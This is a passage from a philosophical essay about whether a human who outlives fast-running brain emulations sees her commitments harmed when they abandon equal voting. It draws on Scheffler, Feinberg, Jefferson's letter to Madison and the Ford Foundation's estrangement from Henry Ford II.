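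Emulation would allow a much cleaner experiment. Researchers could scan a few hundred volunteers and start copies of the same group in several separate towns, all at *k* = 1,000. In one town, the original copies would run for a century without replacement. In another, fresh copies from the first scan would replace the residents every 30 subjective years, after the residents had trained them. In a third, employers would choose which residents to copy. Everyone would answer the same questions every subjective decade.

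If opinions changed as much in the town without replacement as in the others, that would show that long-lived minds change by themselves. If opinions changed only where employers chose the copies, governments worried about values would need to regulate employers more than education. The researchers could also let one town's economy grow quickly and hold another's constant, with minds in both towns thinking at the same speed. If values changed equally fast in both, that would be evidence against Hanson's link between growth and values.

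The century would take 37 days. The official would probably give much the same answers to the same questions at its beginning and its end.

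## Whether it is worse to live to see one's commitments rejected

If the emulated towns turned against equal votes during that century, the election official would still have her house, her income and perhaps forty years to live. But she might complain that her cause has failed, that she has to watch it fail, and that people who share a world with her have overruled her. Someone who died the year before the emulations arrived would have escaped the last two, but the cause would still have failed.

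### Needing other people to carry on

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks people depend on their successors far more than they notice. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, lectures that became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Few people would be indifferent just because they would not be there to see it. Many would also lose interest in what they were doing, because cancer research, political reform and even having children would seem less worthwhile. Yet people willingly work on such projects now, knowing that they may die before the results arrive.

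Part of the horror is that everyone you love would die early. Scheffler removes that part by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people live out their normal lives but nobody can have a baby. James describes a world of apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds this believable. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. If he is right, then in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we manage to care about things while knowing that we will die, but would find it much harder if we knew that humanity was about to end.

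Scheffler admits he is speculating about how people would react, and Hanson doubts they would take it so badly. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson compares them to colonists on Mars who see an asteroid hit the Earth. They would be very sad, but they would carry on, and might take their lives more seriously than before. Callard worries instead that humanity would be "a pyramid scheme" if each generation's life got its meaning from the next, because the last generation's life would have none, so neither would the life of the generation before it, and so on back to us. Hanson replies that people can value belonging to something long-lived without drawing all their meaning from whatever comes later.

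The official's world has not ended, so she may already have what Scheffler says she needs. He considers in a long footnote whether successors who drop our practices are good enough. He thinks most of us hope that future people will share our most important values, but that human survival also matters to us apart from this, even though we know that values will change in ways we would not welcome. He doesn't go so far as to say that we care only that somebody shares our values and keeps up our traditions. If that were so, humans without our values would be no help, and another species with them might do just as well. A new species of person might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history was connected with ours.

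Emulations would do fairly well on this test, since the first of them would remember human childhoods. Seana Shiffrin's comment on the lectures, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, would make the official's loss look smaller still. Shiffrin thinks we would dread losing the human practice of valuing things more than losing our particular projects. Emulations who argued about how to count votes would be continuing that practice.

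The official might settle for a middle outcome in which her successors drop her rule but hold values that descend from hers. Speed-weighted voting might qualify if the emulations adopted it to give every subjective year of life an equal say. If they adopted it because fast emulations wanted more power, the official could reasonably deny that the voting rule descended from anything she believed.

Scheffler's account also explains what she has lost. He thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. People join traditions partly for this reason, and come to see themselves as looking after values that will one day belong to someone else. They also take comfort in thinking that if they could survive their own deaths, they would still be "socially at home" in the world, a belief nobody has been able to test until now. Scheffler says that only survival could give us everything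 we want, and that survival is not an option. The official, however, does survive into the age of her successors, and finds that she is not at home there.

It is also unclear how long a value must last to satisfy its supporters. Scheffler mentions the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Most of us can accept that, because we need humanity to survive only for "a healthy and indefinitely long period after our own deaths". Suppose the emulated cities keep equal votes for 300 subjective years before abandoning them. No country has given every adult an equal vote for half that long. The official's rule would then have lasted longer than most reformers could hope for in the emulations' time, but less than four months in hers.

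Hanson describes a related preference by asking people to compare a civilisation of a billion people that lasts ten generations with one of a million people that lasts 10,000 generations. Both contain the same number of lives, but he says people clearly find the longer-lived civilisation nobler. Neither he nor Scheffler considers a civilisation that lasts 67 generations for the people in it but two years for somebody watching.

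### Whether the dead can be harmed

Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us, because the dead cannot suffer anything. If he was right, a farmer of 1700 lost nothing when his descendants stopped going to his church after his death. But the official lives to see the cities drop her rule, so she does lose something, and emulation would have created a harm that people used to escape by dying.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he imagines a man who spends thirty years building an institution. In one version of the story, it collapses a month before his death, but his friends hide the news and he dies content. In another, it collapses soon after he dies. Feinberg thinks the collapse harms the man in the first version even though he never learns of it, and that delaying it until just after his death should make no difference. It harms the man as he was when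 alive, working for something that was going to fail. On this view, the farmer has as much to complain about as the official, and outliving her cause does not make its failure worse for her.

This does not mean that every disappointed wish harms somebody. Derek Parfit imagined that you meet a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. You hope he is cured, and later he is, but you never hear about it. Parfit found it hard to believe that the cure makes your life go better. He thought it more plausible to count only desires about your own life. The official's desire for equal votes might count, because she spent her career running elections and the fate of equal votes affects what her work amounted to. A neighbour who merely approved of equal votes would have a weaker case.

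There may be no fact that would settle the argument. The LessWrong post *Whether to care about the desires of the dead* points out that you can consistently define fulfilling a desire so that the person must be alive at the time, or so that she need not be. The author thinks that asking which definition is true is a badly posed question, though the choice between them matters for ethics. It also matters a good deal for the official, because the more seriously someone takes harm to the dead, the less the speed of the emulations adds to what people have always suffered.

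### Having to watch

Most people hope to die before at least some of those they love. Scheffler says one reason is to avoid the grief, since if you die first you suffer one great loss instead of many. He calls this "the efficient organization of personal disaster". People could usually avoid seeing their causes lost in the same way, by dying first, but the official cannot. She has already lost hers at 47, and she has decades left in which to hear about it.

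An example from Scheffler suggests why she would not be satisfied by no longer reading the news. Suppose you have stopped caring about things because humanity is about to end, and an all-powerful being offers either to give humanity a future again or to give you a drug that makes you wrongly believe it has one. Hardly anyone would think these equally good. Your distress is about something outside your own mind, so relieving it does not deal with its cause.

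The official's case is awkward for the view that only experiences can harm us. On that view, her grandchildren could solve her problem completely by secretly replacing her newspaper with one in which the cities still held the old kind of election. She would probably be furious if she found out, and not just because they had lied. Still, the pain of watching is an additional harm, and it could last forty years.

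Some of that pain might come from surprise. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would take it as calmly as we take our own deaths. But it is more plausible that knowing in advance would soften the official's much smaller loss. A child who was five when the emulations arrived would grow up knowing that a custom in the cities might last only a few weeks, and might never come to care how the emulations voted. The child would escape the official's disappointment by having less of a stake in the future, which is another kind of loss on Scheffler's account of valuing.

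### How long a generation may rule

If the official says that the emulations had no right to abandon the rule, the emulations could quote Thomas Jefferson. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson (1789) argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy its produce without owning it. He wrote that the dead have no powers or rights over the earth, so they cannot bind the people who come after them. In his view, if Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa and spent it on food and drink, the next generation of French people would have owed the Genoese nothing.

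Jefferson first imagines a generation born on the same day, who all come of age at 21 and die 34 years later, to work out how long their decisions stay valid. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looks instead for when most of the adults who made a decision will have died. Using the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths, he calculates that a society with that many births a year would contain 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this up to 19 years. After that, he says, every public debt, law and constitution expires, and anyone who still enforces it acts by force and not by right.

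Letting each generation repeal old laws would not be enough for him. Repeal needs a majority that can get its way, and factions, bribery and unequal representation all obstruct majorities, so a law that expires on its own is easier to get rid of.

At *k* = 1,000, nineteen subjective years last about a week of objective time, and a two-year emulation era would contain 105 such terms. This calculation, which neither Jefferson nor Hanson makes, combines Jefferson's term with Hanson's typical speed. It assumes that emulations would die at the same rate in subjective time as humans did in Buffon's table, which is probably false. If they all had century-long careers and their ages were evenly spread, half of them would have retired after 50 subjective years, or 18 days. If they never died, a majority of them would never be dead, so Jefferson's rule would let the first emulated generation bind the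 rest forever, which he would have hated.

The official can answer more simply that she is still alive. Jefferson would take power from the dead, but most of the adults who lived under the old rule with her will still be alive thirty years later, so by his own test their laws have not expired. He gives no advice for a world in which one population's laws last for decades and another's for a week, though he says that one generation is to another "as one independant nation to another". Taken literally, this would let the cities vote as they please while her county kept one vote each. She would then have no more right to complain of being overruled than a Norwegian has when Brazil changes its electoral law.

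Her complaint is stronger where humans and emulations share a government. Even there, losing a vote is not in itself an injustice, and her own principle may count against her. If ten billion emulations and eight billion humans each cast one vote, and a majority chose to weight later votes by speed, that majority would have abolished equal voting with the authority it got from an equal vote. She could argue that no majority may take away the vote that gave it authority. Jefferson would partly agree, since he thought no generation could bind the next, but his view would only entitle a later generation to restore equal votes.

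The official could still object if nobody consulted her. A dead person cannot be consulted, so her successors do her no wrong by failing to do so. The official can be consulted, but only slowly. If she takes a week to reply to a proposal, Jefferson's nineteen years will have passed in the cities, and the people who asked for her opinion will have lost their authority to act on it.

James Madison did not accept Jefferson's argument. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises his reply as saying that the living owe the dead a debt for the improvements they made. Emulations would owe humans an enormous debt for designing the computers and scanning the brains, and many of those humans would still be alive to collect it. This might be a good reason to look after the official, but it is a weaker reason to let her choose how the emulations govern themselves.

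Madison also thought a nineteen-year limit wildly impractical, and most later commentators have agreed, according to Coursera's description of a course on Jefferson. A one-week limit would be worse for her than for the emulations, because she would barely have time to read each constitution, while they would have nineteen subjective years to get used to it.

### Henry Ford II and the Ford Foundation

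Even at ordinary speed, people have occasionally lived to see an institution abandon them. Edsel Ford created the Ford Foundation in 1936 to protect the family from new taxes on large estates, according to *This Day In History*. His son, Henry Ford II, took control of it after his grandfather died in 1947, as Scott Cutlip recounts. Henry II did much of a founder's work, resigned as chairman in 1956, and stayed on the board for another twenty years.

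Ford left the foundation's board in December 1976, at 59. His resignation letter listed several grievances, though Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that the press concentrated on one. Ford called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that he could hardly find any recognition of this in its work. Jane Takes On History's *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation?* (2024) quotes a passage in which he says he found even less understanding of it at many of the universities that took the foundation's money.

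Ford's larger cause had not failed, since his family's foundation posed no danger to American capitalism. He had watched the foundation change as a member of its board, and he could stop watching by resigning. He seems to have minded most that people who depended on business profits took so little notice of where the money came from.

Ford had more to do with the outcome than a betrayed founder would, though critics of the foundation treat his resignation as a warning to donors. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2018) points out that he appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's mission, and that he played a dominant part in choosing its leaders. It rejects the suggestion that he had neglected his duties. On this reading, people he had helped to choose pursued a mission he had commissioned, and he disliked the result. Humans who carefully chose whom to scan could end up in the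 same position.

Ford and his family could still argue, and once they won. The Capital Research Center, which is hostile to the foundation, says that his brother Benson asked the foundation three times to help a struggling Detroit hospital that served the poor, and it refused each time. Henry asked too, and the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, told him that hospitals were not part of its programme. Henry's wife, Cristina, reminded Bundy that the old man had given the foundation his fortune instead of leaving it to his own children. Eventually another board member, Robert McNamara, changed Bundy's mind, and the hospital got $100 million, though Bundy made it clear that there would be no more.

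A dead founder could not have kept asking. But the Fords were famous and rich, they had allies on the board, and everyone involved lived at the same speed. An institution running at *k* = 1,000 would go through the 29 years between Henry's taking control and his resignation in about eleven calendar days. If the family's campaign for the hospital had taken one calendar year, an emulated foundation would have gone through a thousand years of other business before it gave in.

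### What the living can still do

In his conversation with Callard, Hanson imagines us trying to persuade our disgusted ancestors that we are not so bad. The official could actually have this conversation with any successors willing to slow down for it. She could listen to the case against equal votes and see whether it changed her mind, whereas Carlsmith could only guess whether a good argument would have changed Aristotle's mind about slavery.

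Living to see one's commitments rejected might make the change easier to accept. Callard gives one reason, which is that people can see what they would give up more easily than what they would gain. The ancients valued small communities and wars in which every man fought, and they could not have foreseen the creativity that became possible once people gave these up. Someone who dies before a change can judge it only in advance, but the official would also see its results. She might find that the cities still removed bad rulers peacefully, and that this was what she had mainly wanted from elections. Hanson suggests that people can care about their successors' lives at different levels of detail, for instance by wanting them to enjoy music without insisting on any particular kind.

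Her successors might also see more of her in themselves than she sees in them. Hanson gives the example of the transporter in *Star Trek*, the sort of copying machine that divided philosophers in the 2009 survey. He says that if you ask people about to step in whether the person who comes out will be them, they split about evenly, but if you ask people who have just stepped out whether the person who went in was them, they all say yes. Emulations could similarly look back over 67 generations and see the official as one of their own while she still disowned them. Callard thinks it makes sense to be more confident when looking back, because we know more about the past. But people also tend to approve of whatever made them who they are, so the emulations' approval would not prove that the official was wrong to withhold hers.

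Talking may achieve nothing, since adults seldom change their opinions permanently, and it could even backfire. Callard warns that future people might make bigger changes because we reject them, as children of strict parents sometimes do. If the official campaigned for equal votes every day, young emulations might turn against the idea partly because of her.

If she failed, she could take up something else, which the dead cannot do. She might also live to see the cities change their minds again. Henry Ford II died in 1987 with the quarrel unresolved. Thirty-seven years later, in Fortune's *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their decades-long estrangement* (2024), the foundation celebrated its reconciliation with his family and quoted with approval his remark about being a creature of capitalism. An emulated foundation running at *k* = 1,000 would go from the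 resignation to the reconciliation in less than eighteen days.
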